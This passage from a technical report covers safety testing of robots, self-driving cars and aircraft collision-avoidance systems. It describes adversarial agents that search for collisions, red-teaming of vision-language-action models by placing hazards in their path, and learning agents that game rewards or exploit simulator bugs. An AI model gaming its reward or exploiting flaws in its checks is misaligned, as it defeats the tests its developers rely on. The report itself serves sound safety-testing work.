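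| Stops twice | Collision | 0.0059 | −5.13 | 94.87 |
| Runs at the robot once | Collision | 0.00066 | −7.33 | 92.67 |

Without a bonus, the agent would not try to cause a collision, because the penalty for unusual behaviour is larger than the penalty for a miss. With any bonus above about 2.6, the agent earns more by causing a collision. It then chooses the pedestrian who stops twice over the one who runs at the robot. Stopping twice is nine times as likely and is probably more informative about the robot's braking.

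The reward ignores how severe a failure is. Once the agent can cause one, it tries only to make the sequence of events more likely, so it prefers a common low-speed bump to a rarer full-speed crash. Developers who care mainly about serious injuries could count only collisions above a certain speed as failures. They also need a realistic probability model. If the model underestimates how often pedestrians stop, the agent will look for other ways to cause a failure.

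### Near misses in simulated air traffic

The aircraft study shows how to run such a search when almost everything inside the simulator is hidden. Lee and colleagues had prototypes of the collision-warning system ACAS X only as compiled software, so they could not read its internal state. Their agent therefore chose the seed of the random-number generator at each step, and the seed determined what the simulated pilots did next. Replaying the same seeds returned the simulation to the same point.

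Neighbouring seeds have nothing in common, so a neural network has little to generalise from. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the seed sequences it has tried. At each point in the tree, the algorithm either tries a new seed or repeats an old one, favouring seeds that have led to high returns or that it has rarely tried. When it leaves the tree, it picks seeds at random until the run ends, then updates its estimates for every choice along the way. At a point it has visited N times, it limits itself to roughly 0.5 × N^0.85 different seeds, or about 25 after 100 visits. Without this limit, it would keep trying new seeds and learn little about any of them.

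Lee and colleagues counted a near mid-air collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 simulated runs per encounter, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000 runs per encounter. Ordinary random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a conflict, so these figures are not accident rates. The search may also have missed near mid-air collisions in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, so the results don't show that those encounters were safe.

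The most useful finding came from encounters between three aircraft. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. It then gave them all the same climb rate to follow, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it. Other near misses happened only when a pilot swerved violently towards another aircraft at the last moment. The simulator treated such swerves as rare, but they are even rarer in real flight because pilots receive early traffic alerts that the simulator left out.

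Lee and colleagues also adapted the reward to compare two systems. They ran two copies of the simulator side by side with the same seeds, and rewarded the agent when one system failed and the other didn't. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions, 27,000 in all. In 28 of these runs, ACAS X had a near miss and the older system, TCAS, did not. When they reversed the roles, TCAS alone had a near miss in 39. Robot developers could use the same method to check whether a software update causes a failure that the previous version avoided.

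*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to maritime systems whose internal workings the tester cannot see.

### A simulated worker and a factory robot

The study closest to the campus robot concerns a mobile robot that carries parts around a car factory. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues trained an agent to play a worker who collides with the robot. Ceiling cameras track the robot and the worker, and a predictive controller steers the robot based on where it forecasts the worker will go. As a backup, the robot stops if its laser scanners detect an obstacle in the area they cover, whatever the controller had planned.

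Huck and colleagues connected the real controller's code to a simulator and trained the agent with PPO. At each step, the agent chose the worker's walking speed, up to 1.5 m/s, and turning rate, up to 90° a second. A collision counted as a violation unless the worker walked into a stationary robot or hit a moving one from behind, because the robot is not at fault in those cases.

They calculated the risk at each step as follows:

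- In a collision, the risk is 100 × (1 + v_H v_R / (v_H,max × v_R,max)), where v_H and v_R are the speeds of the human and the robot, and the other two terms are their top speeds.
- If the two are not touching but the robot is moving, the risk is e^(−distance).
- Otherwise, the risk is 0.

A collision therefore scores between 100 and 200, increasing with speed, while a close pass scores at most 1. Unlike the reward in adaptive stress testing, this one reflects severity but not likelihood, so engineers have to judge whether a real worker would walk that way.

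The agent trained with two versions of the reward. One gave a reward equal to the risk at each step, so the reward accumulated over the run. The other gave a reward only at the end of the run, equal to the highest risk reached. For comparison, a third worker moved at random but avoided walls and other fixed obstacles, because a purely random worker kept walking into them.

The worker and the robot started at right angles to each other, head-on, or with the robot behind the worker. The scanners were off or covered a radius of either 1.25 m or 2 m. Combining these nine set-ups with three methods gave 27 configurations. Each ran with three random seeds, for up to 20,000 simulated walks per run.

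The agent caused more collisions than the random worker in 24 of 27 configurations when paid for the highest risk, and in 19 of 27 when paid for accumulated risk. (The count of 27 includes the random worker's own configurations, so these comparisons are probably the nine set-ups with three seeds each.)

The agent's collisions were hardly more varied, though. Huck and colleagues sorted collisions by direction, speed and whether the scanners had triggered, which gave nine possible types with the scanners on and eight with them off. All three methods found all eight types with the scanners off. The table shows how many of the nine each found with the scanners on.

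| Starting position | Scanner radius | Agent, highest risk | Agent, accumulated risk | Random worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right angles | 1.25 m | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Right angles | 2 m | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Head-on | 1.25 m | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Head-on | 2 m | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Robot behind | 1.25 m | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Robot behind | 2 m | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Across the six set-ups, the totals are 38, 37 and 35 out of 54. Huck and colleagues argue that finding more collisions of each type still makes the test more reliable, because a tester is less likely to miss a type that turns up often. The agent also found at least one flaw that engineers could act on, when it learned to approach through a gap between the areas the scanners covered.

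When the reward added up over the run, the agent often learned to avoid a collision because a longer run could earn more. It walked in front of the robot until the scanners triggered an emergency stop, stepped out of range so the robot would start again, and repeated this until time ran out. Suppose the simulation runs at 20 steps a second and the risk averages 0.25 a step, including during stops. A full 30-second run then earns 600 × 0.25 = 150, whereas a slow collision earns little more than 100 and ends the run. The campus robot has the same incentive to wait on the pedestrian strip when it earns a bonus for every second there.

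This behaviour sometimes stalled the simulation. Huck and colleagues reduced the problem by ending a run if the worker stayed within range of the scanners for too long without a collision. Rewarding only the highest risk eliminated it, and the average running time fell from about 57 hours to 34. The agent also caused more collisions with this single reward at the end, although such rewards can slow learning. The study covers only one robot, so this reward may not work as well elsewhere.

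### Driving tests with a stronger rival

Random behaviour is an easy baseline to beat. The driving experiment by Chang and colleagues compared the agent with cross-entropy search, which tunes the settings of a template for the manoeuvre. The agent has no template and chooses its steering and acceleration at every step from the readings of several simulated laser scanners.

In the single-lane platoon, cross-entropy search found more crashes per simulation than the agent did, and each simulation took half as long, so it would have caused about ten times as many crashes in the same time. Chang and colleagues suggest that the narrow scenario and the template partly explain this. In a single lane, the car can do little except accelerate and brake, so a template probably covers most of the useful manoeuvres. The agent's reward may also have hindered it, because until the end of a run it earned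 points for speed and for moving forward, whereas making the car behind crash often requires hard braking.

On the multi-lane road, where the car could also swerve, the agent caused fewer crashes than cross-entropy search in the same computing time, but they were more dangerous, with an average risk score of 0.40 compared with 0.23. The score combines the distance between the crashing vehicles, how hard they braked and their speed. In the platoon, cross-entropy search had the higher score, 0.17 compared with 0.11. A developer with a few days of computing time might therefore choose the agent for the open road if finding fewer but more serious crashes is more useful.

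Reinforcement learning may appear to outperform random testing because of a flawed measurement, or fail to outperform it because the agent is badly designed. An earlier study had reported that reinforcement learning, combined with a search for several objectives at once, outperformed random testing of a self-driving system. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the comparison under the same settings but removed a distortion in how the earlier study measured collisions, and the advantage disappeared. They then redesigned the agent, and the new version did outperform random testing.

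### Placing a hazard in a robot arm's path

For a robot arm that works alone at a table, the danger often depends on where an object is. *RedVLA* adds one hazardous object to an ordinary scene and moves it until the vision-language-action model under test does something unsafe. The instruction to the robot stays the same.

The search begins by recording the gripper's path during a run in the ordinary scene. Simple rules then pick out places where an added object is likely to get involved. They mark where the gripper closes, where it travels more than 5 cm in 20 steps, and where it reverses vertical direction at least three times in 20 steps over a height of more than 2 cm. A human annotator puts a knife, a wine bottle or another hazard in one of these places, then uses a stand-in model to check that the violation can occur and that the robot could still do the task safely. This takes three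 to five minutes per scene.

The search then runs automatically, without gradients or reinforcement learning. The program runs the model under test and stops if the violation occurs. Otherwise, it finds the point on the gripper's path closest to the hazard or, if the target violation is grasping the hazard, the nearest place where the gripper closed. It moves the hazard 1 cm across the table towards that point and runs the model again, for up to ten rounds. If the hazard would overlap another object, the program halves the step. A knife that starts 3 cm from where the gripper closes gets there in three moves, as long as the gripper keeps closing in the same place.

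*RedVLA* tests six models on 135 scenes in ten categories. In the table below, "task attempted" covers runs in which the robot touched an object it needed but did not finish the task, and "nothing relevant touched" covers runs in which the policy had effectively collapsed.

| Model | Runs with a violation | Unsafe, task completed | Unsafe, task attempted | Unsafe, nothing relevant touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
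| OpenVLA | 64.9% | 36% | 25% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5% | 47% | 41% | 3% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9% | 50% | 38% | 2% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6% | 48% | 40% | 3% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 58% | 34% | 1% |
| π0.5 | 95.5% | 64% | 29% | 2% |

On average, half of all runs were unsafe successes and fewer than 3% were unsafe collapses. π0.5 completed the task in about 67% of runs, but roughly 95% of those successes were unsafe, so it rarely finished the task by going around the hazard.

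Within each model family, the more capable version had a higher violation rate. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of tasks in the ordinary scenes, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA, and its violation rate was 25.6 percentage points higher. In the other two families, the more capable model's completion rate was only one to three points higher and its violation rate about two points higher, so most of the evidence for this trend comes from the OpenVLA family.

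The trend also depends on how the scenes are counted. Each rate in the table gives ten categories equal weight, although the largest has 35 scenes and several have only three. Weighting every scene equally raises OpenVLA's rate to about 87% and π0.5's to about 96%, which cuts the gap between them from 31 points to under 10. OpenVLA's low average comes largely from 14 scenes where the violation requires two events in order, such as turning on a stove and then putting a book on it. Its rates in those scenes were 23 to 28%, probably because it often failed to complete the first step. A less capable robot can look safer because it completes fewer of the actions that lead to a violation. Similarly, the untuned models that Peng and colleagues tested often looked safe because they never touched anything.

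The 95.5% figure overstates the chance of an accident in a single run of a given scene, because the search gives a model up to ten rounds and stops at the first violation. When the adjusted scenes were run again on the model they had been adjusted for, a single run produced the violation only 46 to 71% of the time. Before any adjustment, the annotators' placements already produced it in 39 to 57% of single runs. Much of the violation rate therefore came from people choosing hazardous positions for objects such as knives. The automatic search raised the rate by about ten percentage points on average across models.

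In a test on π0, random starting positions produced clearly fewer violations than the chosen ones, while random orientations made little difference. The search needs a policy that can already do the task, because a robot that wanders has no consistent path to target. *RedVLA* also uses the recorded runs to train a guard and tests some of the scenes on physical arms.

### Searching for conditions that make a robot fail

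Two related methods look for conditions in which a robot fails at its task, whether or not the failure is dangerous. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses a reinforcement-learning agent that varies conditions such as the lighting, the colour of the table and the object to be picked up.

They first record a limited number of runs under different conditions and label each one a success or a failure. A network then converts an image and a short description of each run into 512 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. If d is the distance between two points, the training loss is d when the two runs had the same outcome and max(0, m − d) when they had different ones. This pulls failures together and pushes them at least m away from successes.

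A PPO agent then moves through this space. At each step it proposes a point, and the program looks up the nearest recorded run. If that run failed, the agent earns a reward that shrinks as the distance between the two points grows. If it succeeded, the agent receives a small penalty. Choosing the same failure repeatedly is also penalized, which encourages the agent to look elsewhere. The robot policy doesn't run during this search, so each step takes very little compute. But everything the agent learns about failures comes from the recorded runs and the network's estimate of what resembles them.

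Sagar and colleagues gave the agent 500 pairs of conditions, each with one that led to success and one that led to failure, and checked whether it ranked the failure higher. It did so in 80.7% of cases on average over three tasks. The best vision-language model, GPT-4o with five worked examples, scored 54.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The agent also found up to 23% more distinct weaknesses than the vision-language models. On 21 conditions it had not seen in training, its accuracy ranged from 61% to 80%, depending on the task and the robot policy.

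The choice of learning algorithm mattered a great deal. Soft actor-critic, which Chang and colleagues used for driving, scored only 52.2% on the pairs. But the benchmark does not settle whether the problem needed reinforcement learning, because it compares the agent with other learning agents, vision-language models and small image networks, not with a simple search through the same 512-dimensional space. The order of the changes also has no obvious importance, since a black table in dim light is the same scene whichever change comes first.

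In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) change the object's shape and search for shapes that make the robot policy fail, without using reinforcement learning. A vision-language model or a person marks some points on the object's surface to move and others to hold still, and the rest of the surface deforms smoothly with them. The program generates many deformed objects, tests the policy on each in simulation, and keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates. It then copies these shapes, slightly moves a random selection of their points, and repeats the process.

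The tests covered grasping household objects, opening drawers and inserting plugs. The deformations found by the search lowered the success rate by 62 to 99% relative to the original object, depending on the task and on who chose the points. For grasping, the reduction was 76%, which would take a policy from 90% success to about 22%. When Goel and colleagues kept the objects close to their original shape, the success rate still fell by 43 to 61%. These smaller changes seem more useful to a developer, since a factory is more likely to receive a slightly bent plug than a severely deformed one.

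On the grasping task, random deformation reduced success by 65.1%, compared with 76.3% for the full search, with the same method of choosing points. The search still helped, but random changes to an object's shape were enough to expose most of the weakness.

Both methods look for task failures, so they would need a different score to find safety violations. A robot that fails to pick up a bottle may only have closed its gripper on air, which breaks no safety rule. In *RedVLA*, garbling, reversing, replacing or deleting the instruction in ordinary scenes cut task completion from 94% to between 41% and 47% and raised the violation rate from 0.5% to about 5%. Most of the failed runs still broke no safety rule, partly because those scenes had no added hazard. Goel and colleagues' search could keep the shapes with the most violations instead of those with the fewest successes. If the developers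 wanted unsafe successes in particular, it could count only violations in completed runs. Sagar and colleagues' method would also need new labels, because it builds its map of the conditions from task outcomes. Both groups also retrain the robot policy on the failures they find.

### When reinforcement learning is worth the expense

The main considerations are how many choices the search has to make and whether later choices depend on earlier ones. In *RedVLA*, the hazard's position on a table has two coordinates. Testing every position within 10 cm in each direction, at 1 cm intervals, would take 441 runs. At a maximum of 26 seconds each, those runs would take a little over three hours of simulated time, so testing every position is practical. A simulated worker who picks one of three speeds and one of three turning rates every second for 30 seconds has about 4 × 10²⁸ possible walks, which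 is too many to test, and a good move at second 20 depends on where the robot has gone by then.

An agent that reacts to the robot also has an advantage when the robot's behavior varies between runs. Huck and colleagues assumed that the robot would respond the same way every time, so a fixed list of the worker's moves would reproduce a collision. With noisy sensors or a partly random policy, the same list might miss the robot on the next run, but a trained agent can adjust the worker's moves as the robot responds.

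However, long sequences don't guarantee that reinforcement learning is the best choice. Lee and colleagues, Huck and colleagues, and Giamattei and colleagues all measured their gains against random behaviour. When Chang and colleagues compared their agent with a stronger alternative, the agent found fewer crashes than the alternative in the same computing time on both roads. Engineers can often reduce a long sequence to a few settings, such as a worker's fixed walking speed, when the worker stops and how far the worker then turns. Cross-entropy search could explore those three numbers quickly. But a worker following this script could never step in and out of the scanners' range repeatedly and might not find the gap between them, so the faster search could miss failures the engineers didn't anticipate.

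It therefore makes sense to begin with the search that needs the least computation and move on only if it stops finding anything useful. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* proposes first testing the settings that look hardest for the robot, then spreading the remaining tests evenly. This works best if failures cluster, so that one test in roughly the right place reveals a whole group. For the campus robot, the developers might start with pedestrians who step out at the shortest distances and in the poorest light. Next, they could tune a few scripted walks with cross-entropy search. They would then train an agent for a day or more only to find collisions that need several well-timed moves, such as when a pedestrian draws the robot towards a parked van, steps aside and comes back while the robot is reversing.

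## Sorting real hazards from simulator errors

A search for violations can leave engineers with hundreds of recorded runs. Many will show the same strategy, some will break a rule without endangering anyone, and some could happen only in a simulator. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that places a can in a basket and lets go. The can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s within one 4-millisecond physics step, although the robot isn't touching it, and the can flies out. A monitor with a rule against dropping objects would report a violation, but the fault is in the simulator, so no change to the robot would fix it.

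### Why agents find simulator errors

The can flew out because PhysX, the physics engine, detected an overlap between the can and the thin basket wall when the two were not touching. Its collision detection mishandles very small triangles, and some pieces of the wall are that small. PhysX pushes overlapping objects apart within a single 4-millisecond step, so clearing the typical false overlap of 21.5 mm takes a speed of 5.4 m/s. The robot's policy gained nothing from this error, but an agent rewarded for dropping objects could learn to place cans where the error occurs.

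Learning programs have exploited simulator errors for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes simulated creatures that shrank to a few cells because the simulator then used a larger time step. A force meant to correct the resulting errors gave them free energy, so they could vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. *AI Finds A Way* recounts how agents playing hide-and-seek pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle and forced it through the wall. Other agents in the same game "surfed" on top of boxes, because the simulator let them apply a force to themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground. Simulators that are neural networks have similar flaws. One agent, trained inside a network's imitation of the video game Doom, learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming.

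Recent robotics work still faces this problem. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports that policies for robot hands often exploit unrealistic physics, typically friction, and then fail on hardware. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) adds two penalties to a humanoid's reward to discourage it from exploiting the simulator.

Optimisation favours such errors even when the simulator is right on average. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this the simulation optimisation bias:

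bias = E[highest simulated return] − highest true expected return ≥ 0

An agent trained to maximise harm tends to pick strategies whose harm the simulator exaggerates. Suppose ten strategies each have a true harm score of 5, and the simulator independently scores each one 1 point too high or too low with equal probability. A strategy picked at random scores 5 on average, but the highest score is 6 unless all ten errors are negative, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. An agent can also learn to repeat a simulator bug. Random testing might push a ramp through a wall once, but an agent that earns reward for this does it again, until most of its runs may depend on the same bug.

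### Replaying and shortening a run

Engineers should first check that they can reproduce the violation. Zhou and colleagues rebuild the scene from its random seed and resend the recorded motor commands from the first physics step. Starting from a saved state partway through is less reliable because PhysX cannot restore a state exactly once objects are touching, so the new run drifts from the old one by millimetres to centimetres. If a full replay doesn't match the recording, the recording is probably missing something that affects the run. Until the engineers find it, they cannot tell whether a different outcome comes from their own changes or from the missing factor.

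Some simulators and policies behave differently every time, so a single replay proves little. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) repeated a run 30 times and measured how often it failed. They tested this method on an elevator system, a wheeled rover and a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model.

They then cut the run down to a short sequence that still fails. In their worked example, the rover passes 20 waypoints and leaves its track at the 17th. They discard everything after the 17th and start the rover at the 9th. It still fails, so they try later starting points. The rover fails from the 13th waypoint but not from the 15th, so they try the 14th, and it fails again. That leaves four waypoints to examine instead of 20.

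Shortened runs also reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they leave less time for random differences to build up. On two of the three rover tracks, the median shortened run from the improved version of the method reproduced the original failure every time. But shortening the same run ten times on one track gave ten different starting positions, so the starting point may not be important.

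The length of the remaining sequence is a clue to what went wrong. If the last two seconds alone are enough to make the campus robot hit someone, its braking is a likely cause. If the collision happens only if the robot also took a detour half a minute earlier, the engineers should check the route planner.

### Changing one thing at a time

The next step is to vary friction, mass, delay and the simulator's time step, one at a time. The campus robot's emergency stop triggers 1 m from a person, which is slightly too late at top speed. The table starts from the robot's usual delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1.5 m/s².

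| Change | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 m | Hits the person at 0.4 m/s |
| Delay of 0.15 s | 0.975 m | Stops 2.5 cm short |
| Slippery ground, braking at 1.2 m/s² | 1.24 m | Hits the person at 0.8 m/s |
| Robot 50% heavier, same braking force | 1.43 m | Hits the person at 0.9 m/s |

The collision gets worse on slippery ground and with a heavy load, both plausible conditions, so it is worth fixing. It disappears when the delay is slightly shorter, so the engineers should also measure the delay on the real robot. A violation that occurs at only one exact value of friction or mass is more likely to be a numerical error, although it could be a real but narrow hazard.

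The time step needs more care because a long one can cause false collisions. At 1.4 m/s, the robot should stop about 7 cm short of the person. But if the simulator checks the distance only every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel up to 14 cm before the stop triggers, and it may hit the person at almost 0.5 m/s. With checks every 0.01 seconds, it stops at least 5 cm short. The collision is therefore a simulator error, unless the real sensor also takes only ten readings a second.

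Changing a setting can alter parts of the run unrelated to the violation. Zhou and colleagues therefore leave the run untouched until 0.1 seconds before the suspicious contact, then limit how fast the engine can push the affected object away. Of 40 failed runs with a false or violent contact, 21 succeeded under this limit and 19 still failed. Of 19 successful runs with such a contact, 10 became failures. An obvious physics error in a recording is therefore weak evidence that the error decided the outcome. In 133 control runs without a suspicious contact, the same limit changed no outcomes.

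If lower friction makes the robot arrive half a second late, it may miss a pedestrian when replaying recorded commands, even though the agent could have adjusted and still hit them. Engineers should repeat the test with the agent free to react. If the violation recurs, friction affected only its timing.

Errors can also come from the test program. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) pushed a simulated humanoid as it walked. A sideways push of 0.5 m/s toppled it in 88% of runs, but a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side toppled it in only 50%. All the robots had started together, so every push came at the same point in the stride. Adding more robots would have made the estimate more precise without correcting it. When Bora varied the timing of the push and averaged over four directions, the fall rate while walking rose steadily from 3% at 0.5 m/s to 47% at 2.0 m/s.

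An energy check can reveal simulator errors that people would miss on video. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) recovers a simulated system's energy formula from data. For a swinging two-link arm, the recovered formula matched the correct one almost exactly. Making one link 10% too heavy changed the energy of the upright position from 19.60 to 21.07, so comparing this energy with its expected value could expose a wrong mass. However, the method did not work at the simulator's standard time step of 0.2 seconds.

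### Grouping runs with the same cause

Engineers can group runs automatically by where and how they fail, but the groups depend on the algorithm. When Valle and colleagues grouped rover failures that varied in position by only about 5 cm, one standard algorithm split them into three groups and another put them all in one. Grouping too broadly is also risky, because a shortened run might then reproduce a different failure from the one being investigated.

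If a single fix removes several errors, that is better evidence that they share a cause. Zhou and colleagues corrected the way PhysX handles small triangles and reran the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations. The number of demonstrations with a suspicious contact fell from 18 to 1 when placing a can in a basket, and from 6 to 0 when stacking bowls. Most of the errors in the two tasks had the same source, even though the tasks look different on video.

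### Repeating the run in a second physics engine

If a violation also occurs in another physics engine, a bug in the first engine's contact calculations is less likely to be the cause. Both simulations could still share a mistake, such as a wrong mass for the robot.

If the violation disappears, the reason may be the engine, its settings or the agent. A single setting can cause a difference between two engines. Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 positions in the basket with no robot present. In PhysX, with the benchmark's settings, the can flew out from 91% of them, compared with 5% in another engine, MuJoCo. The MuJoCo figure rose to 42% when they made the engine separate objects faster, and no cans flew out in PhysX when they limited the separation speed to 0.1 m/s.

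The agent may also depend on details of the engine it trained in. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) moved handover policies, which take objects from a person's hand, from the Bullet engine to Isaac Gym. One policy's success rate fell below 20% because it missed the objects or only partly grasped them, while another transferred better. A violation-seeking agent could likewise fail to reproduce a real hazard in a second engine, so engineers should retrain it there briefly before dismissing the violation.

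Two tests meant to compare physics engines should differ only in the engine. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, reports that the same vision-language-action model completed 97.65% of its tasks in a MuJoCo benchmark and none of 68 scenarios in Isaac Sim. The objects, scene layouts, cameras and rendering also differed, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of physics.

It also helps to record how each run fails, because a success rate alone combines different kinds of failure. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) moved a mug-grasping policy from PhysX to the Newton engine and counted unsafe disturbance of the mug separately from failures to grasp the handle.

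According to *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), teams with a mature simulator often can't take on the engineering work of supporting a second one. They can still vary the contact settings in their own simulator, and use a second only to check the few violations that would be most serious if real.

### What an impossible run can reveal

An agent that pushes a crate through a wall has exploited a simulator bug, but its behavior also shows that reaching the other side earns more reward. A real robot might get there through a door. To check, engineers can fix the wall and train again, starting near the original run. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an unplanned example in which researchers patched physics exploits and simulated creatures then evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

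People can also be wrong about what is impossible. *AI Finds A Way* describes researchers who thought a simulated humanoid could not move without its feet touching the ground. When they removed the rule that ended a run after a fall, the humanoid dropped to the floor and pushed itself along with its hips. A physical humanoid might not be able to move this way, but engineers should test a strange run before they delete it.

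### Five causes and their repairs

These tests usually point to one of five causes.

| Cause | Example | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task reward pays for the violation | A delivery robot crosses the pedestrian strip to save time | An agent trained on the task reward alone does it too | Change the reward |
| The written constraint misses the hazard | A robot closes a jar, reopens it and lifts it | The monitor reports nothing, but the contents spill | Rewrite the rule and rescore stored runs |
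| A safeguard has a gap | The emergency stop triggers too late | The stop was working and the robot still hit someone | Trigger it earlier or lower the top speed |
| The simulator permits something impossible | A can shoots out of a basket untouched | The violation disappears when engineers correct the contact | Repair the simulator and search again |
| The constraint forbids something harmless | A person takes a cup from a stationary gripper | The run breaks the rule but could not hurt anyone or damage anything | Narrow the rule |

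It makes sense to rule out a simulator error first, because there is no point in redesigning an emergency stop to prevent a collision that could not happen in reality. One run can have several causes. For example, the robot that crosses the strip has a reward that favours crossing and no guard to prevent it.

To find hazards that the constraint misses, engineers have to watch a sample of the runs that the monitor classed as safe.

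A constraint that forbids something harmless can make a better robot look worse. In *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*, Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to pick up a cube, with penalties for unsafe behaviour. The arm committed fewer violations than an ordinary agent in most categories, but it collided with the cube more often. They suggest this was because it made more successful attempts, and a robot can't grasp a cube without touching it. Counting only hard contacts would be more useful. But they also warn that the way their engine calculates contact points affects the forces it reports, so the engine's errors can make a force limit unreliable.

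### Mapping how far a hazard extends

Engineers can't tell from a single violating run whether the hazard occurs in one rare situation or in half of all deliveries. Kim's study shows how to map where failures occur, using scripted controllers that pick up objects and put them down. Kim first ran 10,000 simulations of each of two robot arms, with the runs spread evenly over the possible conditions. For the Franka Panda arm, these conditions included the object's friction, mass and size, and 33.3% of runs succeeded.

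Kim then divided the range of each continuous quantity into ten parts, kept the parts where the Franka succeeded 30 to 70% of the time, and ran another 10,000 simulations within them. These conditions are the most informative because small changes in them often determine whether the robot succeeds. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

From the Franka runs, Kim fitted a formula for the friction μ* at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass m, in kilograms:

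μ* = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

A 0.1 kg object needs a friction coefficient of 0.43, and a 1 kg object needs 0.82. Kim's text gives 0.62 for 1 kg, which doesn't match the formula. Above about 1.4 kg, the required coefficient exceeds 1.2, the highest value Kim tested, so increasing friction within the tested range would not be enough.

The extra runs improved the risk predictions only slightly. Given one failed run and one successful run, Kim's model assigned the higher risk to the failed one 78% of the time, up from 75% with only the first set of runs.

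This formula describes when the robot fails at its task, which isn't always dangerous. At low friction, the most common failure was running out of time. Above about 0.77, it was a collision with another object, which accounted for 43% of failures. Developers who want to map a hazard should therefore fit the boundary to safety violations rather than to all task failures. For the emergency stop, they could vary speed, delay and braking widely at first, then concentrate on combinations where the robot hits the person about half the time.

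### Deciding what to repair first

Abbas and colleagues assess the severity and probability of each hazard to decide how reliable a safety function must be, following an industrial standard. For a violation search, engineers also need to assess how easily the robot gets into the violation once the situation arises. They can estimate this from the share of training runs in which the agent found the strategy, and from how much they can vary friction or timing before the strategy stops working. To estimate how likely the situation is, they need observations from the place where the robot will work, because the agent seeks the situation out during the search.

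The scores below are invented and run from 1 to 5. The last column multiplies them.

| Finding | Severity | Likelihood | Ease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot crosses the pedestrian strip | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Emergency stop triggers too late | 3 | 3 | 4 | 36 |
| Robot reverses into someone in a blind spot | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |

The blind spot comes last because people rarely stand there. If nobody knows how often they do, its total could be anywhere from 15 to 75. It would rank first with a likelihood of 4 or 5, second with 3, and last with 1 or 2. Assuming a 3 would put it second and hide the possibility that it is the most urgent problem. A few days of counting people behind the robot could provide the missing likelihood.

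Severity can also be unknown, especially if it depends on simulated contact forces. The emergency stop's total would then range from 12 to 60, and the stop would rank first only if its severity were 5.

Multiplying scores is crude, since a death is far more than two and a half times as bad as a bruise. Engineers should therefore first examine any finding where someone could be killed or seriously injured, whatever its total score, and treat an unknown severity as high until they have evidence that it is lower.

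## Changing the robot in response to what was found

Once engineers know why a violation happened, they usually have several ways to prevent it. A fence along the pedestrian strip would keep the campus robot off it, and a penalty in the robot's reward or a guard that stops the robot at the edge might do the same. The fence works whatever the software does. The penalty works only if retraining succeeds and carries over to new situations, and the guard works only if it detects the problem in time. It therefore makes sense to consider the most dependable repair first, and less dependable ones if it is impractical or removes only part of the danger.

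| Repair | Campus example | Cause it answers | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard by design | Fence off the strip | Any, if the hazard can go | The fence |
| Limit speed or force in hardware | Cap the motors at 1.2 m/s | A safeguard that acts too late | The motor controller |
| Correct the reward or constraint | Deduct points for crossing | A reward that pays for the violation, or a rule that misses the hazard | Retraining, or a planner that uses the new values |
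| Retrain the task policy | Train on the corrected reward | A learned habit | New situations resembling the training |
| Add a guard | Stop at the edge of the strip | Whatever the other repairs leave | Sensors, predictions and a safe way to stop |

This order is based on reasoning rather than on an experiment that tried all five repairs on one robot. Designers of industrial machinery follow a similar order. They eliminate a hazard through design if they can, then add safeguards, and rely on warnings last.

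### Fences, speed caps and force limits

Developers can often remove a hazard by changing the workplace instead of the robot. They could open a second depot exit so that the permitted route is the shortest, or have a person close the jar before the robot arm carries it. The search results can show where such a change would help. In *RedVLA*, violations depended heavily on a knife or bottle lying where the gripper closed or travelled, so keeping those areas of the table clear would probably prevent many of them without changing the model.

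A hardware limit is the next choice when people have to share the space. The campus robot's emergency stop triggers 1 m from a person, which is too late at the top speed of 1.5 m/s. With its delay of 0.2 seconds, the robot can stop within 1 m only below these speeds:

| Condition | Braking | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1.5 m/s² | 1.46 m/s |
| Slippery ground | 1.2 m/s² | 1.33 m/s |
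| Robot 50% heavier | 1.0 m/s² | 1.23 m/s |

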